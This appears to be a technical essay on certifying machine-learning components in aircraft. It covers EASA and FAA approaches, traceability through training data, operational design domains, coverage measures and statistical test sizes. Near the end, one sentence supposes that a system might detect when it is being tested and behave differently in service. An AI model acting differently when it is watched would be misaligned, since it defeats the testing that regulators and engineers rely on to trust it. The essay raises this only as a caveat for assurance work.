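The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so delays to the standard matter for the rules too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main worry about ED-324 is whether it will be ready in time. EASA will also recognise the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic management, covers the machine learning constituent from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice, including experience from real certification projects.

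### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from individual applications. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it commits to using existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. It favours gaining experience in lower-risk uses first and adopting industry standards where suitable. When a project raises a question that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item.

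The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays under the designer's control, from learning AI, which adapts while in operation. The FAA will begin with learned systems. If a network's weights changed during flight, the test results would apply to a version that no longer existed. The FAA avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because they might suggest an internet connection.

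Another of its principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a person. The FAA holds the designer responsible for showing that a system meets its requirements, and is concerned that people who think of the system as a copilot may come to see it as answerable for its mistakes. Pilots might also expect the system to fail in the ways a human colleague would.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The table below follows the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues and applies each characteristic to the distance estimator.

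| Characteristic | Meaning | Question for the distance estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | How far are its estimates from the measured distances? |
| Behaviour | What it outputs inside and outside its ODD | What does it output at night, or when the camera is facing a motorway? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | How large will its errors be on new approaches? |
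| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is | How far can the system rely on an estimate of 2.1 miles? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | How far does the estimate move if the image gets slightly brighter? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the images include every distance, angle and light level in the ODD? |

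In avionics, "unintended behaviour" usually means behaviour that no requirement specifies. The FAA uses the term for whatever the model outputs when its inputs are outside the ODD. If the estimator misjudged the distance on a sunny approach well inside its ODD, the FAA would count that as error in its intended behaviour. This definition makes unintended behaviour easier to test, because engineers can deliberately feed the model inputs from outside the ODD. It also means that the requirements for error and sensitivity have to cover every strange result inside the ODD.

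The six characteristics also explain why the FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that ends up on the aircraft. DO-178C also relies heavily on evidence about development, but with conventional software, engineers can inspect the design and code and compare both with the requirements. With a network, they may have a well-documented training process and still be unable to tell from the weights what the network will do. In that case, testing the finished model provides the most direct evidence available.

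Even so, measurements cannot fully replace process evidence. If the distance estimator scores 99.5% on test images taken from the same flights as its training images, the score is much too high, and only the records of how the team collected and divided the data would show this. Measuring data completeness also depends on process evidence, because someone first has to decide which conditions the data should cover. An applicant would need both kinds of evidence, so the practical disagreement is over how much of each is enough.

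Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two authorities split, companies might have to certify the same equipment twice, at a cost that could rule out machine learning altogether. They want both authorities to endorse ED-324 once it is published, as they did DO-178C. AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, also asks regulators to recognise each other's safety findings, and warns that moving too quickly could lead to rules that nobody can reconcile later. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in a single approval, but they are probably right that a split would duplicate work.

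### The Recommended Cruise Level network

The clearest example of the FAA's method is a small network from Collins Aerospace called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation.

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the function offered no new capability and was meant to test the route to certification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year. Ford said that Collins trains such networks on the ground and freezes them after verification, so the same input always gives the same output.

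The function is at DAL D. Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that covered three subjects:

- The network's structure, its intended use and its ODD.
- The training data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

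The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q). The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA held the network to the same safety standard as equivalent conventional software, with no reduction in assurance for being only one component of a larger program.

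This is progress, because an authority has accepted training data and statistical test results as part of the case for an airborne function. But Collins avoided many of the hardest questions. It did not have to find substitutes for the objectives that fit a neural network worst, those on low-level requirements and structural coverage, because they apply only from DAL C, the highest level in the draft standard.

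The task was also unusually easy to check. A conventional algorithm can do the same job, so engineers can in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such reference, so people have to label the correct answer in each image.

The account of the agreement also comes largely from the applicant, since Cofer and Ford both work at Collins. An issue paper settles how a company will show compliance but does not approve a finished product. Neither account mentions the network being used in airline service.

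### Has EASA approved a trained component?

Several manufacturers have applied to EASA for approval of machine-learning systems, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There is no clear sign that EASA has granted any. EASA (2026) lists its concept papers, proposed rules and research in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, but names no approved system.

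ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, could be an exception under a broad definition of machine learning. The FAA's roadmap describes the ACAS X family as using weighted risk models "developed through machine learning". The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA has accepted ACAS Xa and that it gained approval for European airspace in March 2025. These approvals set a precedent for using machine learning to design avionics, but they do not show that EASA has accepted a neural network based on learning assurance.

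## Tracing requirements through data to a trained model

In the altitude alert, LLR-58 links to two lines of code that a programmer wrote to satisfy it. The distance estimator works from pictures of a runway, but much the same code could run a network that reads road signs. The two networks would differ mainly in their weights, which no programmer wrote, so developers need something else to link the requirements to.

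### Why a weight has no requirement

Suppose the distance estimator has two million weights. An engineer could not trace one of them to a particular requirement, because changing it slightly would shift the estimates for many images of wet and dry runways, both near and far. The requirements also don't explain the weight's value, since retraining the network from different random starting weights would probably produce a different value and much the same accuracy.

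In their analysis of DAL D, Dmitriev and colleagues assume that mapping weights to functions is practically impossible, and conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. One DO-178C category they considered for the weights was the parameter data item, a file of settings that changes what a program does without changing its code. If the weights were classified this way, DO-178C would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a short table of settings but not for a large network.

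They chose instead to treat the whole trained network as the low-level requirements, to which programmers can trace the code. This only moves the break in traceability to between the high-level and low-level requirements, because nobody can say which weights satisfy which high-level requirement. If the weights count as part of the code, the break falls between the low-level requirements and the code, because nobody wrote low-level requirements for the weights.

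### The route through the data

Developers replace the missing link with a longer route through the data. The table follows one requirement for the distance estimator, with invented numbers.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Requirement | ML-12: on wet runways, the estimate is within 5% of the true distance for at least 99% of images |
| ODD parameter | Runway surface: dry, wet or snow-covered |
| Data requirement | DR-31: at least 200 training images of wet runways in each half-mile band of distance |
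| Dataset | Training set 7, with the flight, camera and label for each image |
| Training run | Run 52: training set 7, training settings, software versions, starting weights |
| Frozen model | Version 3.1, with a checksum (a number computed from the file to reveal any change to it) |
| Test set | Test set 4: 1,500 images of wet runways, tagged ML-12 |
| Result | 1,491 images within 5% (99.4%): pass |

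If the installed network misjudges a distance, engineers can trace its version number back to the training run and the images, and check whether the dataset contained similar scenes. If someone tightens ML-12 to 3%, engineers can find the data and tests they need to review again. But the link between run 52 and version 3.1 records only that the run produced that version, not why its weights should satisfy ML-12.

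EASA asks for most of these records in Issue 02 of its concept paper. Applicants define the ODD's parameters, write data quality requirements and collect data to match. They trace each dataset back to its source, including intermediate versions, and show that they can reproduce every processing step. They also specify the learning algorithm, its settings, how the starting weights are chosen, and the hardware and software for training. Applicants who use public or purchased data may not control the original source. EASA lets them treat a later stage as the origin if they explain how the data were managed up to that point.

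### Defining the operational design domain

EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and those for the machine learning constituent the operational design domain (ODD). Applicants trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the operational domain where one exists. Carmakers use "operational design domain" to mean the conditions for the whole system (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

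For the distance estimator, the two might look like this:

| Parameter | Whole system (operational domain) | Network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day and night | Sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | Any in which the aircraft may land | At least 5 miles |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered | Dry, wet or snow-covered |
| Distance | 10 miles to touchdown | 3 miles to half a mile |
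| Approach angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | 2° to 4° |
| Camera blur | – | Up to 2 pixels |
| Dead pixels | – | Up to 0.1% of the image |

Most of the network's ranges match the system's or are narrower. At night, for example, the aircraft flies without this cross-check on satellite navigation. The range of approach angles is wider, which EASA allows in exceptional cases because data from beyond the normal limits can improve a network's performance within them. The last two rows have no counterpart in the operational domain because they describe the camera. One limit may also depend on another. For example, the team could accept visibility of two miles once the aircraft is within a mile of the runway.

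The camera rows also determine how to treat sensor faults. A few dead pixels are inside the ODD, so the training and test images must include them and the network must tolerate them. A frozen image is outside the ODD, so the system needs a monitor that detects the fault and discards the estimate. EASA expects requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting inputs unlike those the developers planned for.

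EASA wants experts to review the ODD parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another, but it doesn't prescribe a method for deriving them. Werner and colleagues propose a method that turns a description of how people will use the system into tables of ODD parameters, including how often each value occurs. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same task. The extra detail is useful only if it includes the conditions that affect the network.

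### From one requirement to images and tests

ML-12 says nothing about how to collect images, so the team has to write data requirements that make it possible to train and test for it. EASA's list of subjects for these requirements includes relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, protection from corruption, completeness and independence. For ML-12, the team might write:

- **Coverage:** the data include wet runways in every band of distance, visibility and sun height.
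- **Labels:** the recorded distance for each image is accurate to within 0.5%, because ML-12 allows an error of only 5%.
- **Origin:** each image has a record of its flight, runway, camera and time.
- **Independence:** images from any one approach go into only one of the training, validation and test sets.

The tests follow from the same requirement. Normal tests use wet runways within the ODD and compare each estimate with the measured distance. Robustness tests go beyond the ODD, for instance with water on the lens, and check that the system rejects the image.

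To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the data points in each. For example, five bands of distance, three of sun height, three runway surfaces, three bands of visibility and two of blur make 270 boxes. At 200 images per box, developers would need 54,000 images. Ten parameters with four bands each would make more than a million boxes, so developers have to decide which combinations matter.

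EASA also expects the data to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in the right proportions. This can conflict with completeness. If one approach in 200 is to a snow-covered runway, a representative set of 10,000 images will contain only about 50 with snow. Developers can fill such gaps with altered copies of real images or with synthetic ones, but EASA prefers test sets built from real data, with synthetic data only as a supplement.

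For low-criticality systems, EASA may relax the independence requirement and accept some overlap between the test set and the data used in training. This overlap would make the test results less trustworthy, although the records would be easier to produce.

### The runway-sign classifier at DAL D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built much of this chain for a hypothetical system called the Runway Sign Classifier. As an aircraft taxis, a camera photographs the signs beside the runways and taxiways. A network draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Ordinary text-recognition software reads the sign's text.

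The paper considers three uses of the same network. Reading the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them is DAL D. Warning the pilot and then braking at a "do not enter" sign is DAL C. Guiding an aircraft that taxis itself is DAL B or A, depending on the aircraft type.

The system-level requirement is to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. For the network, this became a requirement to recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high in a 128 by 128 pixel image. The conversion depends on the size of the signs and the camera's field of view, so a new lens could make it wrong without anyone editing either requirement.

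A script placed a flight simulator's viewpoint near signs at four US airports, in varying weather and light, and saved each image with the correct bounding box. The team generated about 1,000 images and kept 500, using 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. It also hand-labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Reviewers checked the training images against the written requirements, because the team counted the images as part of the high-level requirements. The team put the test images in folders named after the requirement they tested. Some robustness images showed poor light, and others showed objects that had text but were not signs.

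The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real images combined, against a requirement of 95%. Dmitriev and colleagues call this score precision, but they divide the number of correct detections by the number of signs present, which is usually called recall. The score therefore does not fall if the network finds a real sign and also draws a box around a nearby lorry. False detections do count against the network in the robustness images without signs, but the requirement still traces to a passing test that omits part of what "precision" normally means.

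The study lists 11 development and verification objectives that apply at DAL D and concludes that a developer can meet all of them under the existing standard. The team skipped three, on architecture and the target computer, because it saw nothing in them specific to machine learning. Two more, on whether high-level requirements comply with and trace to system requirements, were met automatically because one set of requirements served as both. The method was mainly tested on the five objectives for developing, reviewing and testing against the high-level requirements. The system was also not part of an aircraft project and had no formal safety assessment.

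The method works because none of the 11 objectives concerns low-level requirements or source code. At DAL D, nobody has to explain the weights.

### What stopped the classifier at DAL C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then upgraded the system to DAL C. They wrote explicit data requirements for the airport, weather, time of day, distance, and the camera's height and sideways position. They tagged each image with the requirements it met and built a tool that used the tags to produce two-way links between requirements and images, a traceability matrix, and a chart of how many images covered each requirement.

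These records make the data much easier to inspect and gaps easier to find. The listed values form 1,296 combinations, but the simulated dataset carried over from the DAL D study has only 500 images, so most combinations have none. The distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the system requirement covers signs up to 75 metres away. This mismatch shows that every image can link to a data requirement even when the data requirements don't cover the full system requirement. It isn't evidence about the classifier's quality, because the team chose its system-level numbers arbitrarily for a demonstration.

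The team analysed 23 further objectives for DAL C. It met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network instead of the finished code, and could not meet the other five in the usual way. These five include identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, and showing that the tests cover the low-level requirements and every statement of code. Statement coverage is possible for a network, but Dmitriev and colleagues had already noted that it reveals little, because one randomly chosen input can execute all the code.

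The team justified these five objectives through the system's architecture. The team added a second network with a different structure, which another person trained on images from another flight simulator. A monitor compares the two outputs and suppresses them if the sign types differ or if the boxes overlap by less than 32% of the area they cover together. The team chose this limit to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. With this architecture, each network needs only DAL D, while the system as a whole has DAL C.

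This is an established approach in avionics, but it replaces the missing trace with a different kind of evidence. The monitor limits the harm from an error in one network, but it doesn't show why either network is right. The approach also depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Both groups of developers worked from the same data requirements, so if neither network was trained on signs 60 metres away, both may miss one and the monitor will find no disagreement. The team left the DAL B or A version for future work.

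### A mislabelled image, a shortcut and a retrained model

Data records are most useful when a label is wrong. While reviewing failed detections in the DAL D study, Dmitriev and colleagues found that errors in the simulator's setup had produced inaccurate boxes. In such a case, records let engineers trace a bad label to the script that made it, find every other image from that script, correct the labels and retrain the model.

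However, they had a failed detection to start from, and a labelling error may not cause a test to fail. Suppose the distance estimator's labels come from a satellite-navigation antenna 20 metres behind the camera and nobody corrects for the offset. At half a mile, every label is about 2.5% too long. The test labels contain the same error, so an estimate that is about 6.5% too long appears to be only 4% too long and passes a test with a 5% limit. EASA tells applicants to look for labelling errors and for errors that come from relying on a single source of data. To find this one, someone has to compare the labels with an independent measurement, because the traceability links will all be correct.

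It is harder to find a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but not everywhere the system will operate. Suppose every runway in the distance estimator's data is 45 metres wide. A runway looks narrower the farther away it is, so training could produce a network that judges distance entirely by apparent width. The network would pass every test on those runways, but on approach to a runway 30 metres wide, it would estimate 1.5 miles at a true distance of one mile.

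Every link in the chain would be intact, because the ODD lists light, weather, distance and camera condition but not runway width. In conventional code, the same mistake would look like this:

```
Distance := 45.0 / Angular_Width;
```

A reviewer tracing this line upward would ask which requirement the 45-metre runway width comes from. In the network, that assumption is spread over many weights, so the reviewer has no single line to trace.

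Once someone thinks of runway width, engineers can simply add it to the ODD, collect images of narrower and wider runways, and test on them. But images contain far more features than anyone can list. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background and suggests comparing whole images statistically instead. Tests can also target a suspected shortcut. For example, the classifier's images of text on objects other than signs would expose a network that had learned to look for writing rather than signs.

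Retraining a model to improve one behavior can also make another worse. Suppose the developers add 2,000 images of snow-covered runways and retrain the distance estimator, leaving ML-12 and its test set unchanged. The new version estimates distance better in snow, but its score on wet runways falls from 99.4% to 98.8%, below the limit. When a programmer changes line 3 of the altitude alert, engineers can use the trace links to work out what else the change might affect, but retraining can change every weight, so they have to repeat the tests for every requirement.

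A test set also becomes less reliable as evidence when developers repeatedly use its results to improve a network. Dmitriev and colleagues enlarged their simulated dataset from 100 to 500 images, alternating between training and testing until the network reached the required score on the test images. They also studied its failures and corrected the training data. This is sensible development, but it means the test results influenced the network even if no test image entered the training set. They later trained the network further on the real images, so a fair test of the resulting network would need new real images.

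### Lineage and justification

The chain through the data records a model's lineage, which consists of its requirements, data, training run and version. A justification explains why the model behaves as required. In conventional software, a trace link leads quickly from lineage to justification. A reviewer who follows the link from LLR-58 to line 3 can see from the code that the alert is true exactly when A and (B or C) is true. The link from ML-12 leads to version 3.1 of the model, but a reviewer can't tell from its two million numbers why it behaves as required.

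EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it. That is a good reason to require lineage, but lineage is not a justification, since the network that relied on runway width had complete lineage.

There is still a strong case that lineage and requirements-based tests are enough at DAL D. DO-178C does not require developers of conventional DAL D software to trace or review its source code. Requiring them to explain a network's weights would hold the network to a stricter standard than conventional code whose failure has the same minor consequences. The network would also have better records in one respect, because its developers could trace a fault found in service to the data behind it and identify every aircraft with the affected version.

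The comparison is not quite even because a programmer normally has a reason for each line of DAL D code, even if it isn't recorded, but nobody has one for each weight. The programmer can often explain the code when something goes wrong. The DAL D classification also assumes that pilots keep reading the signs themselves, but EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much. After hearing many correct readings, a pilot may stop checking, and a wrong reading could then cause more than minor harm.

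These are reasons to examine the safety assessment closely, and to ask for more evidence if pilots come to rely on the system, but they do not show that DAL D developers should have to explain individual weights. If a wrong output has only minor effects, lineage and good tests provide about as much assurance as DO-178C requires of any other program at that level. This reasoning does not extend to DAL C, where developers of conventional software must trace the source code to low-level requirements and review it against them.

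## When enough tests have been run on a trained model

Developers of conventional software can stop testing when every requirement has adequate tests and those tests reach the structural coverage required at the software's DAL. A single test can reach full structural coverage of a neural network, so developers need another way to decide when to stop. Most of the candidate methods are statistical.

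### One image runs all the code

Most of the distance estimator's code repeats two steps for each neuron:

```
Sum := Bias + Weights * Inputs;
if Sum > 0.0 then Output := Sum; else Output := 0.0; end if;
```

Every image makes the computer run these steps for every neuron, so a single test case can give 100% code coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The same image also achieves two stricter measures, decision coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), because the "if" has only one condition and, among thousands of neurons, some sums will be positive and others negative. A picture of a motorway would give the same coverage, and so would a network with random weights.

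Code coverage is still useful for the conventional software around the network. The code that handles camera faults, for example, has branches that never run on ordinary images.

### Neuron coverage and its successors

Researchers responded by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If the tests push 240 of a network's 300 neurons over the threshold, coverage is 80%. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage and reviews several finer measures that followed.

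| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test |
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | Sections reached by the tests, after dividing each neuron's range of outputs in training into *k* equal parts |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Cases in which a neuron's output falls below or rises above its range in training |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons whose output rises above that range |
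| Top-*k* neuron coverage | Neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer in at least one test |
| Sign-sign coverage, a variant of MC/DC | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers for which two tests show that a change of sign in one, with the signs of the rest of its layer unchanged, changes the sign of the other |

These measures do at least vary between networks and test sets. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

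A gap in neuron coverage is harder to act on than a gap in code coverage. If the tests miss line 4 of the altitude alert, an engineer can read the line and look for its requirement. If they never activate neuron 212, the engineer can't tell what kind of image would, or whether any requirement calls for such an image. High neuron coverage can also mislead. Tests on runways that are all 45 metres wide might activate every neuron in a network that judges distance by width alone, without revealing that it misjudges the distance to wider or narrower runways.

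Most of the evidence is against the idea that test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more faults, which weakens the case for using coverage to decide when to stop testing. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares the coverage of many groups of test inputs with the number of faults each group reveals, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) finds that coverage measures correlate with one another but have little relation to robustness. Higher neuron coverage was weakly associated with lower robustness.

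*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small experiment in which sign-sign coverage did no better. The experiment used 200 test sets of 1,000 images with different shares of adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). The experiment used only one network because the measure takes a lot of computation, and deliberate alterations may not resemble the faults that an aircraft's camera would encounter.

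Coverage may still help testers find new failures. Earlier work had found that tools guided by coverage expose fewer defects than tools that use the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the input). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined that result and found that retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided tools had uncovered. The two kinds of tool seem to find different defects, which is a reason to use both. But nobody has shown that a network with 95% neuron coverage is safer than one with 80%.

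### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their tests cover. They divide the ODD into boxes, as developers do to check whether training data are complete, and require enough test images in each box. They also score each box separately, because a network that is wrong on 0.5% of images overall could be wrong on every image in one rare box.

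When there are too many combinations of conditions to test, a common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as low sun with a wet runway. Ten parameters with four bands each have only 720 such pairs, and each image covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. However, they might miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the camera is blurred.

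Testers also have to know whether they have listed the right parameters. This was one of the subjects of MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year project to find practical ways of meeting EASA's learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' views, which do not bind EASA.

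The contractors identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and tried a range of tools on tabular, image and speech data. No tool could isolate even a few of the factors, and all the results needed expert interpretation. The speech experiments produced nothing useful. Without a reliable way to find missing conditions, full ODD coverage means only that the tests cover every condition listed in the ODD.

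Robustness testing checks a model on small variations of individual inputs. Testers might take a picture of a runway two miles away, blur it by up to two pixels, vary its brightness by 10%, and check that every distance estimate stays within 5% of two miles. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* project concludes that current methods can mostly check robustness only locally, around individual inputs. A good result for one picture does not apply to others, even if a neural-network verifier can prove it for every disturbance in the range. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that output "two miles" for every image would be perfectly stable.

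None of these criteria has an agreed number of tests. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, by NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists coverage of the requirements and the input space among the evidence that certification needs, but leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

### What a run of passes proves

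Statistics can supply a number if testers first choose a failure rate and a level of confidence. Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in service, and testers draw *n* inputs independently from the same conditions. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

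(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,994.2, so testers need to run 2,995 tests with no failures. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass all 2,995 at most 5% of the time.

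If testers want to allow for one failure, they need about 4,740 tests, and they have to decide to allow it before testing starts. If they start again after each failure, even a poor network will eventually pass enough tests in a row.

Testers can apply the same limit to each box of the ODD. To show a failure rate below 1% in one box, they need 299 passes. For the 270 boxes in the distance estimator's ODD, they need 80,730 images. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every box, about 13 boxes would still pass by chance.

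Similar reasoning shows that the distance estimator's test falls just short of establishing with 95% confidence that the network meets ML-12. The requirement allows errors of more than 5% on one wet-runway image in 100, and the network exceeded that limit on 9 of 1,500, or 0.6%. But a network that exceeded it on exactly 1% of images would have nine or fewer such errors in about 7% of tests this size, so 95% confidence would have required eight or fewer.

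### From tests to flight hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers can count hours instead of inputs. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after *T* hours without a failure is about 3/*T* per hour. The table applies this to the FAA's limits for failure conditions.

| Failure condition | Highest average rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running day and night |
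|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

These limits are not set for software, but if a network's errors could cause a failure condition on their own, the errors would have to be at least as rare as the condition is required to be.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show such low rates in any practical time. They also examined redundancy as a way around the problem. Suppose two programs each fail on average once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But to show that the failures are independent at that level, engineers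 would have to watch for joint failures, which would take about as long as testing the pair directly. The same difficulty affects the two networks and monitor in the DAL C runway-sign classifier.

Simulators can run thousands of approaches a day, which shortens testing. Someone then has to show that the simulator reproduces the conditions in which rare failures occur, and real flights may not provide enough examples for comparison.

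Engineers also have to convert errors per image into failures per hour. At 120 knots, the distance estimator covers its range from three miles to half a mile in about 75 seconds. At ten images a second, with errors on 1% of them, it will be wrong seven or eight times on a typical approach. The system could tolerate this by acting only on five consistent estimates in a row. But successive images look almost the same, so if the estimator misjudges one, it will probably misjudge the next. The chance of five wrong estimates in a row is therefore far higher than the 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, it would be if errors were independent.

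### Measuring an error rate on held-out data

When a requirement permits some errors, testers can measure the error rate on held-out data, which developers have not used in training. They then need to know how far the measured rate could be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, gives a general answer. For *n* independent results that each lie between 0 and 1, and any margin ε:

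Probability that the measured and true averages differ by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Here exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Testers score each image 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average score is the error rate. To get within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence, they set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05:

2 exp(−0.0002*n*) = 0.05

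*n* = ln 40 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4

They therefore need 18,445 images. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 73,778.

The size of the network makes no difference, which is a great advantage. But the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest, so it is very cautious when errors are rare. For the 1,500 images that test ML-12, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 99.4% guarantees only 95.9%. A calculation with exact probabilities guarantees just under 99% for the same score.

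Both calculations assume that the test images are independent, correctly labeled, and drawn from the same conditions as the images in service. They also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in service, which may not be true of a system that can detect when it is being tested.

Finally, the network must not depend on the test images. If developers test 20 finished versions and pick the best, they have 20 chances of a misleadingly good score. They can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the versions, which raises the required number of images to 33,424. This correction no longer works if they use the scores to design the next version. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, that evaluating several models on one test set may invalidate the guarantee unless developers control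 the process carefully.

### EASA's objective on generalisation bounds

EASA expects applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds under objective LM-04 of its concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues say this typically involves both extensive testing on varied data and theoretical analysis. Applicants check the bounds against the test set under objective LM-14.

Many theoretical bounds start from the training data and have this form:

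True error ≤ training error + penalty

The penalty is necessary because training adjusts the network to do well on those particular images. One simple way to calculate it is to extend the correction for 20 versions to every network that training could have produced. If each of the distance estimator's two million weights takes 8 bits, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of 16 million. With 54,000 training images, the penalty comes to about 10, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at roughly 1,000%. Such a bound is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would take about 55 billion images.

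Researchers have developed much subtler bounds, and the MLEAP contractors tried several of them on three aviation systems. The table gives the results after training for the four bounds they calculated for all three systems. Each value is an upper limit on the gap between the average loss in training and the average loss over the whole ODD, where loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The limit has to be well below 1 to be useful.

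| System | Adjustable parameters | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 15 | 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 | 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The bounds for the two large networks are vacuous. Both networks still pass the check in LM-14 because the gap the contractors measured on test data is smaller than the bound, but almost any network would pass with such a loose limit. EASA's MLEAP report acknowledges that passing such a loose check does not provide acceptable assurance. The contractors estimate that tight bounds for these networks would require more than a billion training examples.

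The bounds for ACAS Xu are tight because the network is small and has a huge amount of training data. But it is also the system where they are least needed, because engineers can compare the network's outputs directly with the table of known answers it is meant to reproduce. Even a tight bound does not guarantee the right command. The network estimates a cost for each manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest cost. Two costs may differ by only 1%, so small errors can change the choice.

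The contractors also tried redesigning a network to improve its bounds, using a standard set of small clothing pictures. The new network, with about 425,000 parameters, had one bound low enough to guarantee an average loss below 1, which corresponds to giving the correct type of clothing a probability of about 37%. The redesign lowered accuracy on the test pictures from 91% to 89%, still far above what the bound could guarantee.

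These results are a good reason not to rely on training-data bounds for large networks. An applicant can still give EASA a number, because a held-out test set provides a useful bound for a network of any size. The applicant then has to defend the assumptions behind the test set.

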